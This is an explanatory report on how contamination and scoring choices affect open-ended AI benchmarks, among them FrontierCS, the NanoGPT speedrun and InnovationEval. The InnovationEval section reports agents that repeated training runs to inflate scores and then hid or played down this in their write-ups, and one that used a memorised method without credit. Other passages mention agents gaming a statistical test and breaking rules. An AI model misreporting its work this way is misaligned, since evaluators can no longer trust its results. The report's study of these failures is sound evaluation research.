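A program finds the set of ratings that best fits all the wins and losses. The ratings depend only on which of two scores is higher on each problem, so a problem's formula can be strict or generous as long as it ranks solutions correctly.

The two methods can rank the same models differently, as in this invented example:

| Problem | Model A | Model B | Winner |
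|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 35 | B |
| 2 | 20 | 26 | B |
| 3 | 10 | 14 | B |
| 4 | 40 | 45 | B |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | A |
| Average | 40 | 28 | A |

Model A has the higher average, but B wins four problems out of five, which gives B an Elo lead of 400 × log10(4), or about 241 points. A is the better choice for problems like the fifth, though B might be preferable for a mixture of problems.

Contamination affects the two measures differently. Suppose that A scored 100 on the fifth problem because it had memorized the reference solution, and would have scored 15 without it. The leak raised A's average from 23 to 40, which put it ahead of B, but added only one win. Slight familiarity with the methods for many problems could add more wins while raising the average less. If A instead gained 7 points on each of the first four problems, its average would rise by only 5.6 points, but it would go from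 losing all five problems to winning four.

Elo ratings have their own weaknesses. A lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of 80, so chance differences between near-equal solutions can decide many comparisons. In a larger group, a model's rating also depends on which other models take part.

ALE-Bench's performance scale is also based on ranks, but it compares each model with hundreds of people instead of a few other models. This makes it more sensitive to the size of a lead, since a much better program usually overtakes more people. But rank doesn't rise evenly with score, because a tiny improvement can move a model up dozens of places where many contestants have similar scores. A performance of 1,500 on ALE-Bench isn't comparable to an Elo rating of 1,500 on FrontierCS, because the opponents are different.

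### What a model could have memorised

Contestants here submit programs, so new hidden test cases protect only partly against contamination. They stop a model from tuning its program to the exact test, but the model can still submit a good program it has memorised, which works on new inputs too.

Such programs are easy to find because AtCoder's past solutions are public, so ALE-Bench forbids agents with web access from visiting pages that mention AtCoder or the problem's name. In one experiment, Imajuku and colleagues put this rule in the agent's instructions and warned that they would check which pages it had visited. As with the coding benchmarks, the rule works only if the agent follows it.

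Several of FrontierCS's references also come from known contest solutions, including those for Treasure Packing and World Map. FrontierCS has released more than 3,000 solution attempts. Many may be poor, given how low most models scored, but a developer could score them and train on the best. Training on the FrontierCS problems themselves would be direct contamination, while learning the methods from the original contests would be derivative contamination.

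A model that copies an available program gets about the same score as that program. Copying the reference program earns full marks on most FrontierCS problems because of the cut-off, so a very high score there could reflect either copying or skill, while first place in a new contest would not have this ambiguity.

### FrontierSmith: training for open-ended problems

Developers can also prepare a model for these tests without using any of their problems. *FrontierSmith*, a paper by a team that includes several of FrontierCS's makers, describes a system that can make an ordinary contest problem open-ended by adding a restriction. For example, there is a fast, exact way to find the cheapest set of roads connecting a group of towns. If each town can have only a few roads, no fast exact method is known, so programs are compared by the cost of the networks they find.

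A model proposes such changes, and the system keeps the problems that inspire the widest range of solutions. It generates ten solutions to each problem and asks a model to judge every pair:

idea divergence = pairs that use different strategies / all pairs

The new problems averaged 0.42 on this measure, about the same as FrontierCS's 0.40 and well above the 0.14 for ordinary contest problems. Other AI agents then wrote test cases and a scoring program for each problem.

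The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 200 of these problems. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the models' scores. The table compares the results with those from training on other problems. The FrontierCS columns show average scores out of 100 on 172 problems, and the ALE-Bench columns show average performance on the subset of ten.

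| Training problems | FrontierCS, 9B model | ALE-Bench, 9B model | FrontierCS, 27B model | ALE-Bench, 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 327 | 7.70 | 353 |
| FrontierSmith (200) | 10.62 | 634 | 19.82 | 662 |
| Ordinary contest problems (200) | 5.38 | 397 | 11.20 | 529 |
| FrontierCS itself (172) | 11.17 | 558 | 13.98 | 544 |
| ALE-Bench itself (40) | 10.64 | 657 | – | – |
| FrontierCS with random rewards (172) | 3.04 | 377 | – | – |

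The researchers argue that the models learned a real skill. They say familiarity with the format alone can't explain the gains, because a model trained with random rewards saw FrontierCS problems throughout its training and hardly improved. The gains also carried over to ALE-Bench, even though the synthetic problems followed the FrontierCS format. The models learned less from ordinary contest problems, which use the same programming knowledge but have exact answers.

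But a model trained with random rewards can't learn what earns points. Real rewards can teach a model, for example, to submit a valid program that finishes on time, and to settle for a decent solution instead of failing to find a perfect one. These habits would help on both benchmarks without making the model better at designing algorithms. The smaller model had the most to gain from them, since its score of 1.80 means most of its programs were invalid or no better than the baseline.

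The comparison with ordinary contest problems has a similar weakness. Training on those problems rewarded a program only if it passed every test, while FrontierSmith's problems gave partial credit. Some of the advantage may therefore come from more informative rewards rather than from the problems being open-ended. The paper does not include a run on ordinary problems with partial credit, which would help to separate the two.

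The reported gains are also somewhat too large. The researchers tested each model every ten training steps and reported the best result for each measure, which favours lucky results. The run with random rewards still gained 1.2 points on FrontierCS and 50 on ALE-Bench, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Subtracting those amounts from the smaller model's gains leaves about 7.6 and 257 points, so most of the improvement remains. The starting value for ALE-Bench is slightly suspect too, because the untrained smaller model's average over five attempts is exactly the same as its best of five, which could happen only if all five attempts scored the same.

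The models probably learned something useful about optimisation problems and something about how contests of this type award points. Testing them on optimisation tasks that look nothing like a contest would be a good way to find out how much of each they learned. FrontierCS has 68 research problems, such as designing a database index, but the researchers left these out because they need cloud computing. The researchers also tested only models that write a program in one attempt, so it is unclear whether an agent with hours to revise its work would gain as much. Neither model came close to human results. After training, the larger one scored 662 on ALE-Bench, about half the human average on the full set.

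The results of training on the benchmarks themselves are more encouraging about resistance to contamination. The larger model scored only 13.98 on FrontierCS after training on the same problems it was tested on, less than after training on FrontierSmith's new ones. Training on ALE-Bench's own tasks gave the smaller model only 24 points more than training on the synthetic problems did. By contrast, Olmo 3 rose from 66% to 88% on MuSR after training on copies of half of that benchmark's questions. Knowing the questions in advance, and even having access to the scorer, doesn't seem to help much on an open-ended test when the model still has to find good solutions itself.

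However, these models practised on the problems without being given any good solutions, whereas Olmo 3's training included worked answers. A real training set could contain both the contest problems and the winning programs. To measure that risk, researchers would have to train a model on the best public programs for half of the problems and compare its scores on the two halves. Neither ALE-Bench nor FrontierCS reports such a test.

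## The NanoGPT speedrun: an open task with a public record of improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, began in May 2024. Contestants publish the code behind each record, so the next person can start from the fastest version. This makes it fairly easy to see what an AI agent has added to people's earlier work. It also means the best solutions so far are on GitHub, often with explanations of why they work.

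### The rules and the two tracks

Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, asks contestants to use eight Nvidia H100 processors to train a model that reaches a loss of 3.28 on about 10.5 million tokens of web text. This validation text is separate from the training text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts it:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27. Jordan took the target from an existing program that needed 45 minutes to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

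Contestants may change the model's design, the training method and the low-level code, but not the stream of training and validation text. Two runs of the same program end with slightly different losses, so contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target.

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting program |
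| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer (record 3) |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | New attention library (record 12) |
| January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | Smaller batches of text (record 21) |
| March 2026 | 85.6 seconds | Adjustment to the attention code (record 78) |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Lookup table of word sequences |

Muon is an optimizer, a rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of training text. It evens out each change so that a few directions do not dominate. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

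The last record listed shows that an open-ended task can still leave much to gain after nearly 100 improvements. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The computer's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, build a table of the tokens that follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

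Part of this gain looks like contamination of the contest's test. The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation that also occur a few times in the table's source text. On passages like these, the loss is between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Brunborg attributes most of the gain to more ordinary phrases. But looking up copies is effective in this contest, because the target is to predict web text and web text is repetitive.

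As in FrontierCS, a better reference lowers an agent's score. An agent that cuts the program's time from 85.6 to 70 seconds closes 34% of the gap to a 39.9-second record, but 20% of the gap to a 6.7-second one.

All of these times belong to the main track. A separate optimizer track counts training steps (updates to the model's weights) instead of seconds. The architecture and data are fixed, and contestants may change only the optimizer, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. There is no time limit.

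Results from the two tracks can't be compared directly. Suppose one method needs 3,000 steps of 0.10 seconds and another needs 2,700 steps of 0.15 seconds. The second wins on the optimizer track, but it would lose on the main track because it takes 405 seconds, compared with 300 for the first.

### Most of the speedup came from borrowed ideas

In April 2026, METR reviewed 77 main-track records that together had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher used Claude Code to help classify each record's main idea as imported directly from a paper or software library, adapted with significant changes, or invented in the speedrun.

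| Source of idea | Combined speedup | Share of progress (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6× | 14% |

Speedups multiply, so the shares in the last column are based on their logarithms. For imported ideas, the share is ln 6.7 / (ln 6.7 + ln 3.0 + ln 1.6), or about 55%.

Most of the borrowing happened early. The first 20 records made the program 15 times faster, and Muon was the only invention among them. Record 12 cut the time by 30%, mainly by switching to a newly released library. The later records together only about doubled the speed, though a third of them were inventions.

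The machine learning literature up to 2024 could therefore have given a model many of the ideas needed to get from 45 minutes to three, even if its training data didn't include the speedrun. METR distinguishes this indirect contamination from direct contamination, where a model has trained on the contest's code. Starting an agent from the latest record reduces direct contamination, because the agent gains nothing from recalling improvements already in the program. Indirect contamination is harder to rule out, because a paper may contain a useful idea that no contestant has tried yet.

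Human contestants read papers too, so an agent's knowledge of the literature counts as contamination only if the score is meant to measure the agent's ability to invent new methods.

The classification is rough. One of the inventions combines an idea from 2017 with one from DeepSeek, so a stricter judge might have called it an adaptation. Jordan traces even Muon's central calculation to a draft paper by Bernstein and Newhouse. The review also covers only ideas that worked, because the record omits failed attempts by both people and agents.

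The official history credits AI agents with four of the records, each jointly with a person. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep idea, but they did not look very different from recent human records. *Aster* (2026) describes one of these agents and reports speedups of 0.9% for Locus, 1.3% for Hiverge and 1.6% for Aster itself.

Even these small figures depend on which record they are measured against. Aster's 1.6% improvement is relative to a record of 96.8 seconds. By the time its work entered the official history as record 69, other changes had reduced the time to 92.1 seconds, and its entry appears to have reduced it by only about 0.5%. For comparison, record 21 became 2% slower in February 2025 when Jordan changed the timing rules.

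The fourth agent, Station, noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Station probably didn't find the bug from memory, since nobody had reported it. But METR doesn't know how closely the human partners directed any of the four agents or how many failed attempts came first, so it is hard to say how much credit Station deserves.

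A later automated system from the company Recursive seems to have done better. Wang (2026) reported in June that it had cut the main-track time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, or about 3%.

### Agents that could read other people's submissions

Access to an earlier solution helps only if an agent can use it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents the code from one record and asked them to reproduce the next, in 19 tasks. Even with detailed explanations of the code changes, agents using models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini struggled to match the human speedups. Contamination would probably have added little to these models' scores, because they could not make full use of the answer even when given it.

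By 2026 agents were much better at this. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes letting Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 work on the optimizer track for two weeks. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and could read other contestants' pull requests. Claude got the step count down to 2,930 and Codex to 2,950, both better than the best human result of 2,990.

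The agents reached their results largely by combining and tuning methods from public submissions. Claude's final recipe used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that another contestant had posted on GitHub. Claude had stopped working, and it found Contra-Muon only after the researchers restarted its session and the new session fetched the latest submissions. Codex also built on Claude's earlier work.

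The agents made some improvements of their own. In one late round of testing, Claude saved about 20 steps by removing parts of the recipe that were making it worse. But the best public result was 3,225 steps when the experiment began, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, so the public human record covered 235 of the 295 steps between that result and Claude's.

Prime Intellect also ran a session in which every idea had to be new, rather than a recombination of public submissions, papers and earlier runs. Neither agent improved on the baseline. This is fairly good evidence that the agents depended on other people's ideas, but the requirement was strict, and most of the human records in METR's review would have failed it too.

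The researchers also intervened about 100 times. Many interventions were only progress checks, but others corrected rule-breaking or stopped an agent from focusing too much on one method. The final scores therefore reflect some human judgement as well as the public submissions.

### Agents without internet access

Cutting off the internet stops an agent from copying submissions during the test. *NanoGPT-Bench*, from the company behind Locus, tested Codex, Claude Code and a system called Autoresearch, and reports that the agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress. The agents used most of their compute to tune settings, and they tended to avoid implementing changes to the algorithm even when they reasoned about them.

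The agents had about 2.7 days on a machine with eight H100s, while the human contestants made their progress over five months. If the contestants progressed steadily, they took about two weeks to reach the agents' 9.3%, so the agents may have been faster in calendar time. But the contestants were not working full time, so calendar time is a poor way to compare effort.

The agents could still have remembered some of the improvements from training, but this would normally raise their score, so contamination is unlikely to explain such a low one.

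Prime Intellect ran a larger experiment on the optimizer track. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports 153 runs with 18 models. Each run used a machine with eight H200s, a newer Nvidia processor than the H100, and some runs lasted more than a week. The agent could see only its own files, the training data and the installed software, and it could connect only to the model's provider.

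To claim an improvement, an agent had to train a model with its recipe eight times, using fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. A program that the agent could not edit accepted the recipe only if the average loss was below 3.27859. The margin of 0.00141 below the 3.28 target was meant to reduce the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. Earlier agents had sometimes exploited the choice of sample size to pass a statistical test, so the researchers fixed the number of runs in advance.

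The one-in-a-thousand figure applies to a single attempt. An agent that submits many slightly different recipes has many chances to pass, and because the seeds never change, it may choose recipes that happen to do well on those seeds. A final check on new seeds would reduce this problem.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful recipes used ideas similar to published ones, such as limits on the size of weight updates, and almost every model found the same ideas. The strongest models differed from the others mainly in how they ran experiments. They repeated borderline tests on several seeds and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful technique because of mistakes in its code.

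Noise was a large part of the problem. The researchers gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the variation between training runs. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. Some agents also found that comparing two recipes on the same seed removed most of the noise, which let them detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute. Contamination explains this skill less easily than it explains the choice of method, because the agents had to interpret results from their own experiments.

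The two Prime Intellect experiments also allow a rough comparison of GPT-5.5 with and without access to public submissions. It reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could read them, but only 3,234 in August without the internet. METR gives the model's training cut-off as December 2025, so it could not have memorised the submissions from the following spring. This suggests that reading them helped a lot, but the May experiment also had some human help and more time, at two weeks compared with 1.1 days in August.

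Some of the newer models in the same comparison may have later training cut-offs, so their training data may include the spring submissions. Prime Intellect acknowledges that the cut-offs differ, but does not report testing which methods each model had memorized. A newer model could therefore do better because it is better at research, because its training data included more of the contest, or both.

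### How much of the gap Fable 5 and Opus 5 closed

Prime Intellect scored the agents by the share of the gap they closed between a baseline of 3,290 steps and a human result of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 had the best run. After 24 hours it had reached 3,010 steps:

(3,290 − 3,010) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 280 / 690 = 41%

After 8.7 days it had reached 2,726:

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 82%

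Both figures describe the same model on the same task, but reporting only one would give a very different impression. The table compares Fable 5 with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. Its last column uses a baseline of 3,250 steps, which the contest's leaderboard accepted for the same starting recipe.

| Model | Time | Steps | Gap closed from 3,290 | Gap closed from 3,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 24 hours | 3,010 | 40.6% | 36.9% |
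| Fable 5 | 8.7 days | 2,726 | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| Opus 5 | 24 hours | 3,045 | 35.5% | 31.5% |
| Opus 5 | 2.9 days | 2,920 | 53.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 days | 3,234 | 8.1% | 2.5% |

Switching baselines hardly affects Fable 5's final score but cuts GPT-5.5's by more than two thirds. The baselines differ by 40 steps, which is a small part of Fable 5's 564-step improvement but most of GPT-5.5's 56-step improvement.

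The higher baseline is fairer to the agents, because the starting recipe needed 3,290 steps to pass the same check they had to pass. But the human result of 2,600 steps did not go through that check, and it comes from an open pull request, so it is not yet an accepted record. If it also needed 40 more steps to pass, the reference would be 2,640 and Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap.

Fable 5's final score was far better than Opus 5's, but Fable 5 ran for three times as long. At 24 hours, the table's only equal-time comparison of the two models, they were 35 steps apart. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that stage, so the gap could easily be luck. Prime Intellect reports that these two models led the others under equal limits on time, experiments or tokens. This is good evidence that both are strong, but weaker evidence that either is better than the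 other.

The scores are also higher than an average run would produce, because the researchers usually started at least three runs of each model and, after about 24 hours, continued only the most promising one. If results follow a bell curve and two runs differ by 54 steps on average, the best of three should be about 40 steps ahead of the mean. That lead is about 6 percentage points of the gap, slightly more than the early difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5.

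Fable 5's 82% is also not comparable with the 9.3% from *NanoGPT-Bench*, because the agents had different amounts of time and the human references differed. Other tests with similar names differ even more. OpenAI, for example, gives its models a single H100 for less than a day.

### Choosing where an agent should start

An evaluator can start an agent from any record in the speedrun's history. Starting from an old record leaves plenty of room for improvement and lets the evaluator compare the agent's progress with years of human progress, but a recent model may have memorized the human improvements from its training data.

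METR ran into this problem when it started agents from record 12, the five-minute program from November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote, "Let me apply known speedrun improvements", and began with a technique from record 14. It later described a change from record 19 as a known speedup. GPT-5.5 did not mention remembering anything, but it used changes very similar to those in records 18, 22 and 24. METR concluded that the models had probably done much better than they would have without this knowledge, and left the runs out of its main results.

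It then used record 78, from March 2026, as the starting point for comparing what agents and people achieve for the same money. Of the models tested, only Opus 4.8 had a training cut-off after that date. METR asked the models about later records, and none of their answers, including Opus 4.8's, showed any knowledge of them. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model may use a method it learned from a record without being able to identify the record.

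Starting from a recent record causes a different problem, because the program may already contain improvements by other agents. All four agent-credited records came before record 78. Judging by the times in Brunborg's list, they cut the training time by about 4% in total, more than the 1% to 1.5% that METR's two best agents later gained. METR expects an agent to find less to improve in a program that other agents have already worked on, since those agents may have already made the improvements that agents are good at finding.

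So an old record tends to make an agent look too good, and a recent one may make it look worse than it would on a program that only people had optimised. The second problem was probably small for record 78, because agents had contributed so little by then, but it could become much larger as agents set more records. Official credits may also understate agents' influence, because contestants can use AI assistants without listing them as contributors.

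Evaluators could start each model from the first record set after its training cut-off. That would limit direct contamination, but models with different cut-offs would be improving different programs. A 5% gain is easier to achieve on a five-minute program full of obvious inefficiencies than on one that dozens of people have already optimised.

Publishing the experiments gives later models more to learn from. Prime Intellect released the notes and logs from its May runs, and did the same in August. These help anyone checking the results, but they also describe thousands of failed experiments. A model trained on them could know which ideas are not worth trying, and it would keep that advantage even if it started from the newest record.

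## InnovationEval and shadow evaluations: withholding the method

METR tried to keep remembered improvements out of its speedrun tests by starting agents from a record newer than most of the models' training data. InnovationEval, which Epoch AI introduced in October 2026, applies the same idea to a whole research project. An agent has to develop a new way of training language models, and Epoch compares the result with a method published too recently to be in the model's training data. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) introduced shadow evaluations, which go further by taking their questions from papers not yet published.

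Hidden question sets keep answers secret, but a research task often has no single answer to hide. An agent instead gains an unfair advantage from already knowing the method that worked. A model recalls a method if it reproduces one described in its training data, and invents one if it develops it without such a description. The distinction is blurry because most new methods combine older ones, and a model may have read about all the parts separately.

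### What Self-Distillation Policy Optimization does

The human method in InnovationEval is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each problem. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues published SDPO in January 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*.

A common existing method, GRPO, calculates one number for each attempt, called its advantage, which tells the training software how strongly to encourage or discourage it:

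GRPO advantage = attempt's reward − average reward of the group

If one of four attempts passes, its advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failed attempt gets −0.25. Training then makes every token of the failed attempts less likely, even if the mistake was a single character. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

SDPO also uses the reason for the failure. After a failed attempt, the software shows the same model the question again, together with the error message or a successful attempt at the same problem. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the old one:

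SDPO advantage = ln(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

Suppose the model originally gives a token a probability of 80%, then 10% once it has the error message. The advantage is ln(0.1 / 0.8), or about −2.1, so training makes that token less likely. Tokens the feedback does not affect get an advantage near zero. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is not to include n. The model identifies the faulty part of its code without being given a corrected version.

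Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with both methods and tested it on recent programming contest problems. It solved 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

Much of SDPO was already in the literature. Training a student model to match a stronger "teacher" model, token by token, on the student's own attempts dates from 2024. SDPO mainly adds the use of the student itself as the teacher, once it has seen the feedback. A model with a 2025 training cut-off could therefore have seen most of the method in its training data, and InnovationEval withheld only the last step.

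### Two models that had not read the paper

Epoch tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, whose training data predates the SDPO paper. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). It had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results on its own, and its method had to beat a strong existing baseline.

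Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from changes outside the task's scope. When Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the in-scope gain, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods it knew about.

Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Epoch's full report of the same name (Owen, 2026). Owen and Bye treat this as no improvement on the baseline. The original paper reported a 7.6-point gain, so 15% of it would be about 1.1 points and 2% would be less than 0.2, though Epoch's measurements may not match the paper's.

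Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's technology could do. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, which could have lowered its score here, although Fable 5 had the best run in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment.

Both agents wrote up their results misleadingly. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, so that random variation made a useless method look better. The logs show that both agents recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Both agents also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did very little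 or already existed.

Epoch caught this by checking the work and excluded the inflated gains. An evaluator who scored only the write-ups would probably have credited both agents with an invention. Evaluators need the logs for this type of test so they can trace where an idea came from and find experiments the agent left out.

InnovationEval uses only one target method and two models, so it is weak evidence about research in general. SDPO might be unusually hard to think of, or the agents might have done better on a problem where a promising idea shows results sooner.

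### When the model already knows the method

Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while the researchers were finishing the report. The two models' newer training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Model | Access to the SDPO paper | Result |
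|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 2% of SDPO's gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in training data | Highest score, but short of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably in training data | Tried SDPO and gave up on it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Given the paper | Short of SDPO |

Astra built its method from a partial version of SDPO and searched the starting code for that name. It did not mention SDPO or any other earlier work in its write-up. Owen and Bye attribute most of Astra's score to memorisation.

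The test therefore measured different things for the two models. Sol had to find a good idea and make it work, while Astra mostly had to implement an idea it already had. Astra's higher score doesn't show that it is better at inventing methods, though it may well be. The models differ in both ability and knowledge, and the test can't separate their effects on the score.

The comparison still shows how much of the difficulty lies in implementation. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several bad results, although the method works. Sol or Fable 5 could have had an equally good idea and rejected it for the same reason, so their low scores are weaker evidence of a lack of ideas than they first appear. The cleanest comparison is between the two Fable 5 runs, because they use the same model and differ mainly in whether it had the paper. LeakScale's paired adapters allow a similar comparison.

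A published method can be withheld only from models older than the paper. Epoch plans to repeat the test with other innovations, but scores on different innovations will be hard to compare, as are scores on different editions of LiveBench.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has read a particular paper. One simple check is to give the model the title and ask who wrote it. In *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each named four of *Conditional Misalignment*'s five authors. However, many of those authors had written a related paper old enough to be in every model's training data, so the models may have guessed that the same team wrote both. A wrong answer isn't conclusive either, since a model can recall how a method works without recalling who wrote about it.

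### Shadow evaluations of two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues avoided the problem of training cut-offs by working with researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, but had not made them public. The researchers wrote down the main question of their paper without suggesting how to answer it. An agent then tried to produce a paper on that question, and the researchers graded it as they would a conference submission.

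One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional GPU credits. It could use the open web, which would have ruined InnovationEval but was fairly safe here because the findings weren't online.

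The authors rejected both papers. The one on personalities scored 2 out of 6 and the one on tables scored 1.

Without help, the agents reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were reasonable, and the original authors said these resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that no good detector of the intended kind existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed experiments.

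More money would probably not have helped, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance over about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than trying something else.

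Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to check whether the original harness had caused the earlier mistakes. Sol found a dataset with real changes in it, which was an improvement, but otherwise made many of the same mistakes. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for scaling up its best idea or writing the paper.

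Sol reported its negative result honestly in this experiment, while in InnovationEval it left out the repeated runs that had inflated its score. The agents using Opus 4.8 also dropped claims that their experiments did not support. This may be because InnovationEval gave agents a score to raise and these papers did not. But the tasks and instructions differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

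### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed. If an agent had a probability p of producing an acceptable paper on any such question, and the results were independent, then:

chance of two rejections = (1 − p)²

An agent that succeeds half the time would still be rejected twice in a row 25% of the time, and even one that succeeds 77% of the time would be rejected twice slightly more than 5% of the time. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their collaborators to predict the chance of at least a "weak accept", and the median estimate was 30%. At that rate, two rejections would happen 49% of the time, so the result alone should not have changed many minds.

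How the agents failed is more informative than the count. Neither paper was close to acceptance, and both had the same problems. Both also exceeded NeurIPS's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

The graders are a more difficult problem. Someone who has spent months on a question can tell whether an answer is right or new much better than an ordinary reviewer with a few hours. But they may also prefer their own approach, and these graders were co-authors of the evaluation and knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they would like people who disagree with them to join the team for future tests.

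Bias probably does not explain the rejections, because the AI reviewer made similar criticisms without having a rival solution to defend. It could partly explain why the human graders were harsher than the AI reviewer, which mostly gave a "weak reject". To measure the effect, evaluators could ask another human team to answer the same question, then give the graders both papers without saying which is the agent's. The graders would still know their own solution, but they would have no reason to be stricter with the agent's paper unless they recognised its writing.

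Ordinary peer review would avoid the graders' attachment to their own work, but it is very noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

Newer evidence suggests that models have become better at designing experiments and interpreting the results when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested these skills by having a separate agent, the same one for every model, write the code, so a model could not fail by implementing a good idea badly. Across all eight tasks combined, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human expert on each task. Its compute multiplier was 2.3, meaning it needed about 43% as much computing for experiments as the experts did to reach the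 same score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small.

TasteVal is consistent with the shadow evaluations, because Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8 and had a score to guide it. An agent writing a paper must instead decide for itself whether it has answered the question, which is where the earlier agents did worst. Sherburn keeps the tasks unreleased, which guards against direct contamination but not derivative contamination.

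### Giving agents the known method

Evaluators can also give the method to every agent, rather than hide it, and award credit only for doing better. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this in 140 machine learning tasks. Each agent receives at least three strong human methods with complete code, including the best one the researchers could reproduce. On each measurement, the worst of these methods scores 0 and the best scores 0.5, so an agent gains little by remembering a method it already has.

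An agent might still beat the human methods by tuning them to one dataset. To discourage this, Lyu and colleagues test each submission in at least three settings and combine the scores with a geometric mean. With two settings, for example, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would give √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, less than the 0.5 an agent would get for matching the best human method in both. They also limit the size of the agent's model and switch off web search. They found that agents were better at tuning methods than at inventing them, and were far from reliably beating the human methods.

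As with FrontierCS's reference solutions, this protection lasts only until someone publishes a better method. A model could also score above 0.5 from memory if it knew an existing, stronger method that Lyu and colleagues could not reproduce.

### When recall is part of the job

*InferenceBench* (2026) gives agents two hours to speed up a model server, the software that runs a language model and answers users' requests. Engineers have published many methods for doing this, such as processing several requests together. Agents are allowed to use known methods, and can get a good score by choosing one and applying it well.

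This is reasonable because an engineer given the same job would do it too. Someone who wants a faster server doesn't care whether the technique is new. By Angulo and colleagues' definition, remembering SDPO contaminates a test of whether a model could have invented it, but remembering it would be useful in a test of whether a model can improve another model's training.

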